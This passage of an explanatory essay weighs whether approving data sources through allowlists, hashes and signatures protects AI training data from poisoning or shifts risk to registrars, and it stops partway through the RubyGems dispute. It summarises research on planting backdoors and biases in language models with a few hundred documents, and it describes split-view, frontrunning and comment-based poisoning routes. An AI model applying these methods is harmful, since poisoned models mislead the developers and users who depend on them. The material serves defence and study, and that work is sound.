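# Does approving data sources shift trust to whoever controls registration?

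## What source approval means and who controls it

Data poisoning means placing harmful or misleading material in a machine learning model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. The damage may be general, such as lower accuracy or a bias, or it may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor tends to pass them. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, warns in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) that poisoning is hard to detect in large, complex datasets, "especially if data is already compromised at the source". One remedy it recommends is to take data from trusted and reputable providers.

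That advice is the simplest form of source approval. A source is the website, account, archive or organisation that data or code comes from. Approval means someone decides in advance which sources a developer will accept. The developer no longer has to judge every document, but whoever keeps the list of approved sources, or controls a name on it, gains some influence over what the model learns.

### Why web data is exposed

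Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn the model into a useful assistant. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), training datasets often contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from diverse origins, and no team can read that much. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that developers have accepted this because models cope well with random errors and gain from more data. But a very small number of deliberate errors may be enough to compromise a model.

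Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. At 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A developer therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute the poison. Source approval also has to meet a demanding standard, because a single wrongly approved source may admit 250 bad documents even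 if nearly all the others on the list are sound.

Whether the effect lasts is less settled, because Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one brand over its competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poison raised the rate at which the model favoured that brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by less than 3 points after fine-tuning on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that the effects of poison in early training data survived later training on clean data, and did so more strongly in larger models. The planted behaviours differed, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer would be unwise to assume that post-training removes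 the effects of poison introduced during pretraining.

Accounts also differ on whether any of this is already happening. The Australian Signals Directorate states that adversaries are poisoning training data, and cites research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run for the US intelligence community, write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in real-world systems. Both can be true, because hidden triggers are only one form of poisoning and a survey of victims will also count much cruder tampering.

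Many developers filter the documents themselves. But *AI Integrity* notes that filters that detect poison well in controlled tests often become impractical at scale because they throw out too much good data. This makes judging the source appealing.

### Lists of addresses and stored copies

What a developer approves depends on the dataset's form. Some web-scale datasets, which Carlini and colleagues call "distributed", contain only a list of web addresses and none of the content. Others, which they call "centralized", are fixed copies of the content as it stood on a certain day.

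The maintainer of a distributed dataset publishes a list of web addresses, each paired with other data, usually a caption or label. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions; the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Reasons for publishing addresses instead of the content include storage cost, privacy and copyright. Users download the content after the maintainer has seen it, and nothing in the list fixes what an address will return by then. This leaves the dataset open to split-view poisoning, in which a web address serves later downloaders different content from what the maintainer saw.

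With a snapshot, the party who makes the copy (Carlini and colleagues say "curator") collects the content once and gives every user the same files. Wikipedia publishes such copies, and so does Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web. Later changes to the website don't affect the copy, so a bad edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in it even if editors remove it from the website minutes later. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this by getting a bad edit into the snapshot before anyone reverts it. Someone approving a snapshot therefore has to worry about what was on the page when it was copied, rather than about changes after approval, which are the concern with address lists.

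*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with five American and allied agencies, treats general web crawls as a separate and riskier category. Wikipedia has editors who look for vandalism, but a crawl of millions of unrelated sites has no trusted curator and no clean original to compare later versions against.

### Forms of approval

The simplest form of source approval is an allowlist, a list of approved sources; the developer refuses all others. The next simplest is a registry, a record that ties names to their holders. Examples are npm, for JavaScript packages (reusable pieces of code), and PyPI, for Python packages. The registrar is whoever decides what enters an allowlist or registry and can change the record. This is broader than a *domain registrar*, a company that sells and renews internet domain names. The publisher is the party that releases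 content under a registered name. The distinction between publisher and registrar matters because either may be at fault for a bad package.

A signed dataset relies on cryptography as well as on a list. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher then adds a digital signature, which proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved that file. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes such a scheme for AI, in which a developer can declare a training dataset and others can check the declaration cryptographically. Older software inventories such as SPDX can hold file checksums but offer no structured way to track a dataset across versions.

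A signed dataset still needs a registrar, because the signature proves only that some key approved the file, and the user has to learn whose key it is. A certificate authority usually provides this information. It is an organisation that vouches, by signing a certificate, that a key belongs to a website or other named party. The NSA guidance encourages developers to use trusted certificate authorities for this purpose. The key holder and the authority then both hold a registrar's power over the dataset, because one decides what goes in and the other decides whose key counts.

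The same guidance tells developers to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, and to consider demanding formal certification that a dataset is free from known compromised data. But for web crawls, it calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It suggests looking for agreement among many websites instead, and advises organisations that cannot check the data properly to avoid web crawls until some trust infrastructure exists.

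### One photograph and the people behind it

Suppose a veterinary clinic puts a photograph of a spaniel on its website with the caption "spaniel after a bath", and some years later an image model learns from it. Training on that picture is safe only if quite a few people behaved well in the meantime.

The clinic leases its domain name through a registrar and must keep renewing it. If the lease lapses, anyone can take over the name and decide what the old address returns. Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in every dataset they examined. While the lease lasts, the clinic is the site owner and can replace the photograph at any time. So can its web host, the company that stores the file and sends it out, or anyone who breaks into the host's machines.

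Then the dataset maintainer finds the page and records its address and caption. Users trust the maintainer to give everyone the same list, with accurate captions, and to keep insiders and intruders from altering it. The list also needs a host, which is often a public sharing platform. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz found weak separation between customers on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models and datasets, and gained unauthorised access to public and private models. Their example concerns models, but someone who can alter a stored model on a platform might well be able to alter a stored list.

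Finally, the developer fetches the pictures with a downloader tool, often written by a third party. One such tool, img2dataset, accounted for about three quarters of the requests that reached the domains Carlini and colleagues monitored. Safeguards also take effect only if the tool applies them. Two older collections of face images, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with cryptographic hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

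When a hash check runs, the clinic, its web host and any later holder of the domain name can no longer swap the photograph unnoticed. The maintainer still can, because the maintainer computes the hash that everyone else compares against. The check also depends on the downloader tool making the comparison faithfully. Carlini and colleagues state that their proposed defences assume maintainers, curators and downloaders are all honest. They argue that this is the quickest route to some protection because users already trust these parties.

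### Three questions that approval can answer

When people call a source "verified", they may mean that the holder of its name has been identified, that its bytes match what the publisher released, or that its content is sound. A registry record or a certificate helps establish who holds the name, and a hash shows whether the bytes match. Only someone's judgement of the material or its writers can establish whether the content is sound.

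For example, a stranger could post a false claim about a weedkiller in the comments on a gardening website that has had the same owner for ten years. A dataset maintainer copies the page, including the comment, then hashes and signs the copy. A developer downloads the copy a year later and confirms that the domain still has the same owner, the signature is valid and the hash matches. The false claim still enters the training data.

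Comments of this kind are common enough to matter. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the later quality filters. Together, these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) imply that planted comments could survive on roughly 0.13% of pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training dataset whose filters they used. The estimate rests on a single set of filters and may be too high, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not reveal. Still, all of these pages could be on genuine domains with honest owners.

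The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that checksums and signatures verify data only against its source, so they do not cover changes made before publication. The people who run package registries have reached the same view about provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where, from what and by which system a file was built. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* explains that an attestation proves a package's links to its source code and build, but does not make the package secure or trustworthy. Users still have to follow those links and judge the package for themselves.

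A failed check can also mislead. If the clinic's web designer resizes the photo of the spaniel, the hash will no longer match, even though the photo still shows the same dog.

### What older approval systems can teach

Approval of training data is a recent practice with few public failures to study. Package registries and certificate authorities have dealt with the same questions about names and bytes for longer, at large scale and against real attackers. Certificate authorities have vouched for websites since the 1990s, PyPI dates from 2003, and npm dates from 2010. Their record, much of it public, includes stolen accounts, careless staff, and registrars that lost control of their own systems.

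The comparison is weakest on what happens after a failure. When the operators of a package registry learn that a package is malicious, they can withdraw it, and users can delete their copies or install a clean version. A browser maker can stop accepting a bad certificate. These steps don't undo earlier harm, but they do remove its source. Deleting a poisoned document after training does not remove its effects from the model, because they are spread across billions of numbers. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a planted behaviour without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, more training on clean data helped somewhat, though slowly and at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. The fault may also spread to other models, since developers increasingly train new models on text that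 older models wrote.

Packages and web pages also differ in content. A package usually has one publisher and a stated purpose that a reviewer can test it against, while a web page may have hundreds of authors and no particular purpose. The older systems are therefore better evidence of how approval fails than of how much a failure would harm an AI developer.

There are three views on source approval. The first is that approved lists, hashes and signatures reduce poisoning, because they close the easiest routes and leave fewer people able to tamper with the data. The second is that approval concentrates the risk, because anyone who deceives the registrar, gains control of it, or is the registrar can reach every developer who relies on its record. The third is that someone has to keep the record, so the power to change it should be divided and outsiders should be able to see each change. This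 is close to what Carlini and colleagues meant when they called for solutions that do not assume "a single root of trust".

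## The case that approved lists, hashes and signatures reduce poisoning

Defenders of source approval point out that the known attacks require little. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with modest skill and money and no inside knowledge of a dataset, only the list of addresses its maintainer had published. That was enough because hardly anyone compared the files they downloaded with the files the maintainer had seen. A hash check makes that comparison, and the researchers credit it with "perfect protection against split-view poisoning attacks". An attacker would then have to tamper with the data before the maintainer collects it, break into the maintainer's systems or steal a signing key, and far fewer people can do any of these than can register a lapsed domain name.

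The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the part of the Australian Signals Directorate that wrote the guidance quoted earlier, also says that avoiding unknown sources can be "a simple but effective way to reduce the risk" and that prevention often works better than detection for data. This reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Searching trillions of tokens for a few hundred bad documents is impractical, and removing their effects from a finished model is even harder, so it is easiest to act before training.

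### How each check works

An allowlist check uses only a website's domain name. Before a developer's crawler fetches the veterinary clinic's photograph of a spaniel, it looks up the clinic's domain in the list and downloads the file only if the domain is there. The check takes almost no computation and blocks any new website that a stranger sets up. But an entry for a whole domain admits everything on it, including the comments. A list can be narrower. For models, the Australian guidance recommends a register of particular versions that staff have tested and approved, with fresh tests before any new version is added.

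A hash check tests the contents of the file itself. When the maintainer first downloads the photograph, they compute its hash with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 and publish the hash beside the address and caption. Later, a developer downloads whatever the address now returns and computes its hash. The developer keeps the file if the two hashes match and discards it if they differ. To get past the check, an attacker would need a different picture with exactly the same hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make one for SHA-256.

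A hash protects only the bytes it was computed from. LAION released one version of LAION-5B with hashes of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this left the images unprotected.

A bare hash also fails if an intruder edits the published list to replace *h* with the hash of a poisoned file. To guard against this, the publisher signs a manifest, a single list of all the files' hashes. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If an intruder has altered a file or the manifest, the check fails unless the intruder also has the publisher's secret key.

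The NSA guidance recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having whoever revises it sign each revision. Under the guidance, developers should check the database's certificate each time they start a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

A provenance attestation adds a claim about the file's history. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the format used by Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools. A statement lists the files and their hashes, an envelope around it holds the signature, and a bundle around the envelope holds the certificate or public key needed for verification. The user checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the file, and compares the claimed history with the expected one. An unexpected build system, for instance, would be a reason to refuse the file.

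| Check | Failures it stops | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Material from sources that nobody approved | Bad material on an approved site; an approved name with a new holder |
| Hash | Changes to the file after the maintainer recorded *h* | Poison already in the file; a false *h* from someone who can edit the list |
| Signature | Changes to files or hashes by anyone without the key | A stolen key; a careless or dishonest signer; poison present at signing |
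| Provenance attestation | A file from an unexpected source or build system | Poison in the declared source; an intruder inside the build system |

### Six datasets and one downloader

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of every dataset they had studied and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes of the content. Six datasets now have them: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Together these hold more than six billion entries. The researchers also wrote an option for img2dataset to verify the hashes during download. Where they had original or nearly original data, they published a backup copy of the hashes.

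This repair took little effort for such a large system. A more thorough repair would give every user the files instead of the addresses, as the makers of the photo collection YFCC100M did, but that is impractical for most datasets of this kind.

The evidence that hash checks work is mathematical. If the maintainer recorded the right hash and the user's software compares it with the downloaded file's hash, a swapped file fails the check. There is no count of attacks prevented, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

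Uptake has also been uneven. The datasets MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC appeared in 2023, after the researchers had first released their findings, but came without cryptographic hashes. Even a small share of unverified data can matter, because a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model. A developer who verifies five datasets but downloads a sixth without checking it is still seriously exposed to poisoning.

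### The price of an exact match

Web content can change for innocent reasons, such as when an image is re-encoded, resized, cropped or replaced with a higher-resolution version, and a cryptographic hash can't distinguish these changes from malicious ones. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded the Conceptual Captions images again from the same addresses and compared them with the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

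A developer who enforced the check in 2023 would therefore have discarded 62% of the images that were still available and kept a third of the original dataset. Link rot accounts for only 0.4 million of the lost images, and the check accounts for the rest. A newer dataset should lose fewer images than this one did after five years, but it may still lose many. When the same researchers compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a copy from the following April, they counted 175 million modified images out of about 400 million. They used a looser test than a hash, based on an image model's measure of how similar the two versions were.

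The loss may also skew the remaining data. Images on websites that leave them unchanged will pass the check more often than images on websites that are redesigned every few years, and the two groups of websites may well differ in age, language and subject. This is a greater concern with allowlists, because someone chooses what to leave out. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work on how filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people, and advise anyone who removes some sources in favour of others to consider data quality as well as security.

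Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more data than exact hashes such as SHA-256 but would not meaningfully prevent their attacks. A perceptual hash gives the same or nearly the same result for images that look alike, so it would accept the spaniel after a resize. COYO-700M, a collection of about 750 million images, comes with hashes of this type. The security of SHA-256 depends on nobody being able to find a second file with the same hash, but a perceptual hash accepts many files by design. An attacker needs only one that passes and also does harm, and researchers have shown that people can alter images to fool such hashes. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether some other near-match test might do better.

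The NSA guidance instead suggests human review, in which curators periodically download their own datasets again, look for changes, and either confirm that the new content is clean or remove or flag it. This could recover many of the lost images, but inspecting the 1.8 million changed images in Conceptual Captions at ten seconds each would take 5,000 hours. Reviewers working at that speed would probably miss subtle alterations.

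### Checks that nobody runs

A published hash protects only the users whose software checks it. The two face collections, FaceScrub and PubFig, had no official downloader, so users relied on other people's scripts, most of which ignored the hashes. Carlini and colleagues found two popular scripts that could verify them. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required users to run a separate program. People were still downloading FaceScrub at least 7 times a month and PubFig at least 15.

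This objection is serious if hashes are a voluntary extra but much weaker if they are the default, and most of the people who recommend verification now want it built into the tools. Google (2025) describes an ideal in which the machine learning framework handles signing and verification, so developers do not have to change their training code. The NSA guidance says the downloader should discard any file that fails verification.

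These checks are not yet routine in practice. Users of img2dataset have to turn on hash verification, and a user who sees it reject more than half of an old dataset has a reason to turn it off again. Users also have to check the signatures on signed models themselves. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* lists four steps for checking a model from the company's NGC catalogue: install the verification tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate, and run the comparison. The company reports that it has signed all of its own models in the catalogue since March 2025, but does not say how many customers check the signatures.

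A careful user who follows those instructions still relies on the publisher, NVIDIA, because the model, the signature and the certificate all come from its own service. A user without an earlier or independent copy of the certificate would have trouble noticing if an intruder had replaced all three. NVIDIA does recommend checking the hash of the verification tool, which comes from PyPI.

### Hashes taken too late

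Carlini and colleagues say the maintainer must take the hash before any attack. A hash taken later certifies whatever the data contains by then, as happened with the false claim about the weedkiller.

Maintainers can easily record hashes too late without noticing. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some of its domains had expired by the day of release. Hashes taken at collection would have protected those images, but hashes from a fresh download on release day would have captured whatever the domains' new owners chose to serve.

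Adding hashes to an old dataset is even riskier because it requires a trustworthy copy of the old files. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had only numerical summaries of the original images. If the hashes its maintainers later published came from a later download, they can show whether an image has changed since that download, but not whether it changed in the months before. The researchers looked for signs of malicious replacement in the intervening copies and found none, which is reassuring but is a different kind of evidence from a hash.

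The best reply to this objection is that data should be inspected before it is signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated machines and scan it for poison and other malicious content before moving it to internal systems. The NSA guidance adds a signature at the point of entry. The inspection checks the file's contents, and the signature keeps the inspected version from changing afterwards. Inspection is the weakest step because, as both sets of guidance acknowledge, poison can be hard to see. Under the NSA guidance, curators certify their data only "to the best of their ability".

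Even a hash of a poisoned file is of some use once someone discovers the poison. Everyone whose copy passed the check has the same file, so the finding applies to all of them. Without hashes, two developers who used "the same" dataset may have trained on different files, and neither can be sure that the finding applies to them. Google expects signed records to automate a significant part of the response to such an incident. A developer could use the records to identify which models to worry about, although the records would not repair those models.

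### Signed datasets and models

Several projects now try to make these checks routine for AI developers. They work at different stages, from data collection to use of the finished model, and their evaluations measured different things.

*TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) is a scheme for recording the components of an AI system. Each training dataset gets a signed record of its hash, source, licence and time of access. Further signed records cover the training code, the configuration and the finished model's weights (the numbers it learned). Each of these records refers back to the components before it, so an investigator can start from a deployed model and trace the datasets that its maker declared.

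Its designers compared it with two existing formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, and with model cards, the descriptive documents that developers often publish with a model. They considered four uses: declaring training data, detecting poisoning, detecting tampering with a system, and tracing the effects of a known software flaw. They compared only features and used no poisoned data. "Detecting poisoning" here means noticing that a dataset no longer matches its signed hash, so data poisoned before signing would pass. The designers caution that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

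Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, verifies data when it is used, because a dataset that was intact on arrival can later change on the developer's own disks. The researchers mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. They argue that developers should ideally verify data every time they load it. Hashing the data on an ordinary processor is slow, so Sentry uses the graphics processors that train the model.

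Training creates an awkward problem for hashing, because developers shuffle their data and often mix several providers' datasets together. An ordinary hash of a whole dataset depends on the order of its contents. Sentry instead hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

LtHash(*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

Here *M*₁ to *M*ₖ are the items, *h* is a function that turns each one into a short number, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. If three items had the values 5, 9 and 4 and *q* were 10, the total would be 8 in any order. Real values are far longer. Sentry keeps a running total for each provider and, after the last item, uses it to check that provider's signature. The developer therefore learns of a mismatch only after a full pass through the data, when the model may already have trained on the altered items.

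The evaluation measured speed, memory and storage. With small batches from CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, verification took 13% of the time spent preparing data, against 41% for the version on an ordinary processor. For HellaSwag, a text dataset, the shares were 5% and 76%. The extra records added 6.5% and 5% to the storage for the two datasets. These results suggest that the added time and storage need not prevent routine checking, though the training sets had only about 50,000 and 40,000 items, and a large language model's corpus is far larger. Gan and Ghodsi did not test how much poison Sentry would catch. They assumed honest, secure providers and a secure system for distributing keys, and under those assumptions the hash detects any alteration.

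OpenSSF Model Signing, a common format for signatures on AI files, is the project with the most practical use so far. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a manifest of all the files in a bundle, which may include weights, configuration files and datasets. Publishers can sign with a company's own certificates, a bare key, a self-signed certificate, or Sigstore, which ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. This flexibility makes adoption easier, but it also means that signed files carry different levels of assurance. For example, a self-signed certificate can show that the same key signed two releases, but not who owns the key.

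OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the format is part of NVIDIA's catalogue and of Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. These deployment announcements include no measurement of poisoning. Readers can also easily misread what the signature covers. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta created. NVIDIA's signature lets a customer confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but it is not evidence about the data Meta used.

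That gap between data and model is hard to close with signatures alone. A developer can sign a dataset and a model and state that the one produced the other, but the user has to trust that statement. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a mathematical proof that a model resulted from a declared training procedure on a dataset whose fingerprint the developer had fixed in advance. They report that a user can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds, but that producing it took 17 to 31 seconds for each training step. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours if the steps were proved one after another. The method covers only a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small part of a model, and the proof would be just as valid if the dataset were poisoned.

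### Where adoption stands in 2026

Signing has advanced further for models than for the data behind them. In 2025 Google still described extending signing to datasets as a future goal, and Maruseac and colleagues said the same of including details about training data sources in a signature. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the package that carries out the checks, still had the label "alpha" at its October 2025 release. In its March 2026 update, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

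Governments have begun to agree on what AI developers should record. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber security agencies and working with the European Commission, published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. These include a hash of the model and the name of the algorithm used to compute the hash. A separate group of entries covers datasets, including each one's identity and provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that hashes were already familiar from ordinary software inventories, while dataset provenance and sensitivity are additions for AI.

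The agencies state that their list creates no requirement, standard or law, although some countries may already require parts of it by other means. They also call for a digital signature on the bill of materials, to show that the named author signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. That author may not be the company that built the model or gathered the data, so a buyer who receives a correctly signed bill of materials still has to decide whether its author was in a position to know what went into the training data, and whether to believe them.

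## The case that approval concentrates risk at the registrar

Designers of security systems often assume that some outside party will behave well. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) drew on his experience of building a certificate authority to argue that this assumption is a weakness that someone then has to fix by other means. He passed on a test from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others, which replaces "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" wherever a design describes one party trusting another. By this test, a developer who trusts the keeper of an allowlist is vulnerable to that keeper.

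Supporters of approval sometimes make a similar point. SLSA, which sets graded security standards for building software, recommends a stricter grade but acknowledged in May 2026 that with it "the trust root moves rather than disappears". This was after attackers published 84 malicious package files on npm under the name of TanStack, a genuine software project, with valid provenance attestations. Under the stricter grade, users rely on the build platform instead of on each developer, which leaves attackers fewer ways in. But developers on GitHub, where many keep and build their code, currently reach that grade by using a shared build procedure, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

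### One judgement in place of many

Under source approval, developers judge the registrar instead of each source, which is a large part of the appeal. Szabo grants that deciding whom to trust takes effort, and that a third party with a deserved reputation can spare its customers much of it. But developers save that effort by no longer checking sources themselves. If the registrar approves a gardening website that a spammer has quietly bought, perhaps nobody else will examine the site.

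One failure at the registrar can affect every source on the list. An intruder who steals a website owner's password can change that website, but one who controls the registrar's systems can change which sources count as approved or who holds their names. Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) says that administrators of RubyGems.org, the main package registry for the Ruby programming language, can change a package's owners, reset credentials, withdraw packages and run any query on the database. If a registrar also distributes the hashes and keys, an intruder can replace those too.

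Approval makes the registrar a more valuable target. An attacker who would not spend six months on one veterinary clinic might well spend them on a list that twenty AI developers use. Intruders have attacked organisations that vouch for others before, including the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. The registrar needs much better security than the sources it approves, and the need grows as more developers use the list.

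The registrar also depends on other parties. It has to rent servers, renew its domain name, store its code, pay staff and find funding. Its suppliers, employees and funders may each gain some influence over the list, and the developers who use it may not know who these parties are.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that sources fail independently. An open collection draws equally on 1,000 sources, each with a 1% chance per year of being compromised by an attacker. An allowlist admits 100 sources of equal size. These are better run, so each has a 0.2% chance. But there is also a 0.5% chance that the registrar fails, which would compromise all 100 at once.

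The expected poisoned share of the open collection is 1%. For the allowlist, it is the chance that the registrar fails, plus the chance that it does not fail multiplied by the risk at each source:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.002 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The chance of at least one bad source is one minus the chance that all of them stay sound. That gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ for the open collection and 1 − 0.995 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ for the allowlist.

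| Measure, over one year | Open collection | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected poisoned share | 1% | about 0.7% |
| Chance of at least one bad source | over 99.9% | about 18.6% |
| Chance that every source is bad | practically nil | about 0.5% |

A developer who worries about backdoors should probably focus on the chance of at least one bad source, because a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. On that measure the allowlist is far safer. If the harm grows with the poisoned share, as it might when poison makes a model less accurate overall, the allowlist is only slightly safer, and the registrar accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk. This advantage disappears if the registrar's yearly chance of failure is above about 0.8% instead of 0.5%, a difference hardly anyone could detect in advance.

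The chance that every source is bad matters most to people who plan for disasters. A yearly chance of 0.5% adds up to nearly 5% over ten years. If twenty developers share the list, the failure reaches all of them in the same year, and none can use another's clean data. If each developer had a separate list with the same risk, there would be as many failures on average, but they would almost never happen all at once.

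Real sources do not fail independently. Many websites in an open collection may share a web host or run the same software, so one flaw could expose hundreds of them. The registrar's 0.5% would probably also rise as more developers adopted the list and more attackers noticed it.

### The name "kik" and the removal of left-pad

The calculation also leaves out the harm a registrar can do through its ordinary powers, without any intruder. In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu had an npm package called kik. The company behind Kik, a messaging app, wanted the name for its own package. Techdirt's *Namespaces, Intellectual Property, Dependencies And A Big Giant Mess* reproduces the emails between them. Kik's representative asked Koçulu to rename his package. When he declined, the representative warned that trademark lawyers would be "banging on your door", but also offered compensation. Koçulu refused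 again, less politely, and Kik turned to npm, the company that ran the registry.

npm gave Kik the name. npm explained that its dispute policy aimed to provide users with the package they expected, and that many people who asked for "kik" would expect something from an app with over 200 million users. It said that trademark law had played no part and that the decision was "solely an editorial choice".

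Koçulu responded by withdrawing all his packages, 273 of them by npm's count. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often through other packages and without their developers' knowledge. On the afternoon of 22 March, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute. Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a working replacement within ten minutes, but some projects required the exact old version, and npm did not let anyone reuse a version number. npm made an exception and restored the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

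npm stood by its decision and blamed the sudden removal. It pointed out that a transferred name keeps its existing versions, so nothing would have broken if Koçulu had taken no action. Koçulu (2024), in *left-pad*, sees it differently. He writes that npm broke its own rules to take one package from him and should therefore have removed them all, which he puts at more than 350. He says that he asked npm to do this and set no deadline, and that npm sent him a script that removed everything at once. He could not tell how many projects relied on his code, because npm did not show usage figures. At the time, in a statement that The Next Web's *This is what happens when you mess with a coder* (2016) reprints, he called npm "someone's private land where corporate is more powerful than the people". Techdirt accepted that npm had the right to settle such disputes but criticised it for giving little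 explanation and no sign that anyone could appeal.

In this case a publisher stopped other people's software from building, and nobody poisoned anything. npm was also the only party that could restore the missing version, so its central position shortened the disruption. But a name that other people's software already uses is useful to an attacker, and npm could arrange the transfer of one by email. Sven Slootweg, quoted by Techdirt, warned that Kik could now send new code to people who used Koçulu's package, and that strangers could claim the other names Koçulu had given up. npm partly guarded against the first danger by requiring the new holder to use a version number that marked the release as incompatible with earlier ones. It promised to reduce the second by putting placeholders on abandoned names.

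npm's reforms moved more power from publishers to the registrar. According to btw.media, the new rules of 2016 let publishers remove a package themselves only within 24 hours, and sent older cases to npm's support staff; the window is now generally 72 hours. Some users then published packages that depended on every other package in the registry. npm decided to remove those too, as it announced in npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016), and reported that the authors it had contacted cooperated. These were probably sensible decisions for a service that so many projects relied on, but they left more of the registry's contents to npm's discretion.

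### The dispute over RubyGems

In 2025, the Ruby community disputed who should hold the registrar's powers. Developers use two tools, RubyGems and Bundler, to install Ruby packages, called gems, from RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, a nonprofit that began in 2001 as an events organiser, had long helped to pay for the hosting. Volunteers did most of the work to run the service, with some paid help (Brockmeier, 2025, *The RubyGems.org takeover*).

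One GitHub account held the tools' code and controlled access to the live registry. André Arko and Samuel Giddins had administrator rights over it, but Ruby Central's director of open source, Marty Haught, did not. In the summer of 2025 Arko resigned as an adviser to Ruby Central, though he stayed on its on-call rota, and Giddins gave notice as its security engineer. In August Arko announced rv, a tool they were both working on that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler.

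In the second week of September, at Ruby Central's request, another administrator gave Haught control and reduced the access of Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. Ruby Central had the three maintainers' access restored within a week. Then, on 18 September, its board decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the live service and their ability to change the code. Haught removed four people from the GitHub account entirely, which Ruby Central now calls a mistake. The next day Ellen Dash, another maintainer, publicly described a "hostile takeover". Six maintainers ended up outside the project. Ruby Central calls their departure a walkout, but Arko (2025) writes in *We want to move Ruby forward* that Ruby Central kicked them out.

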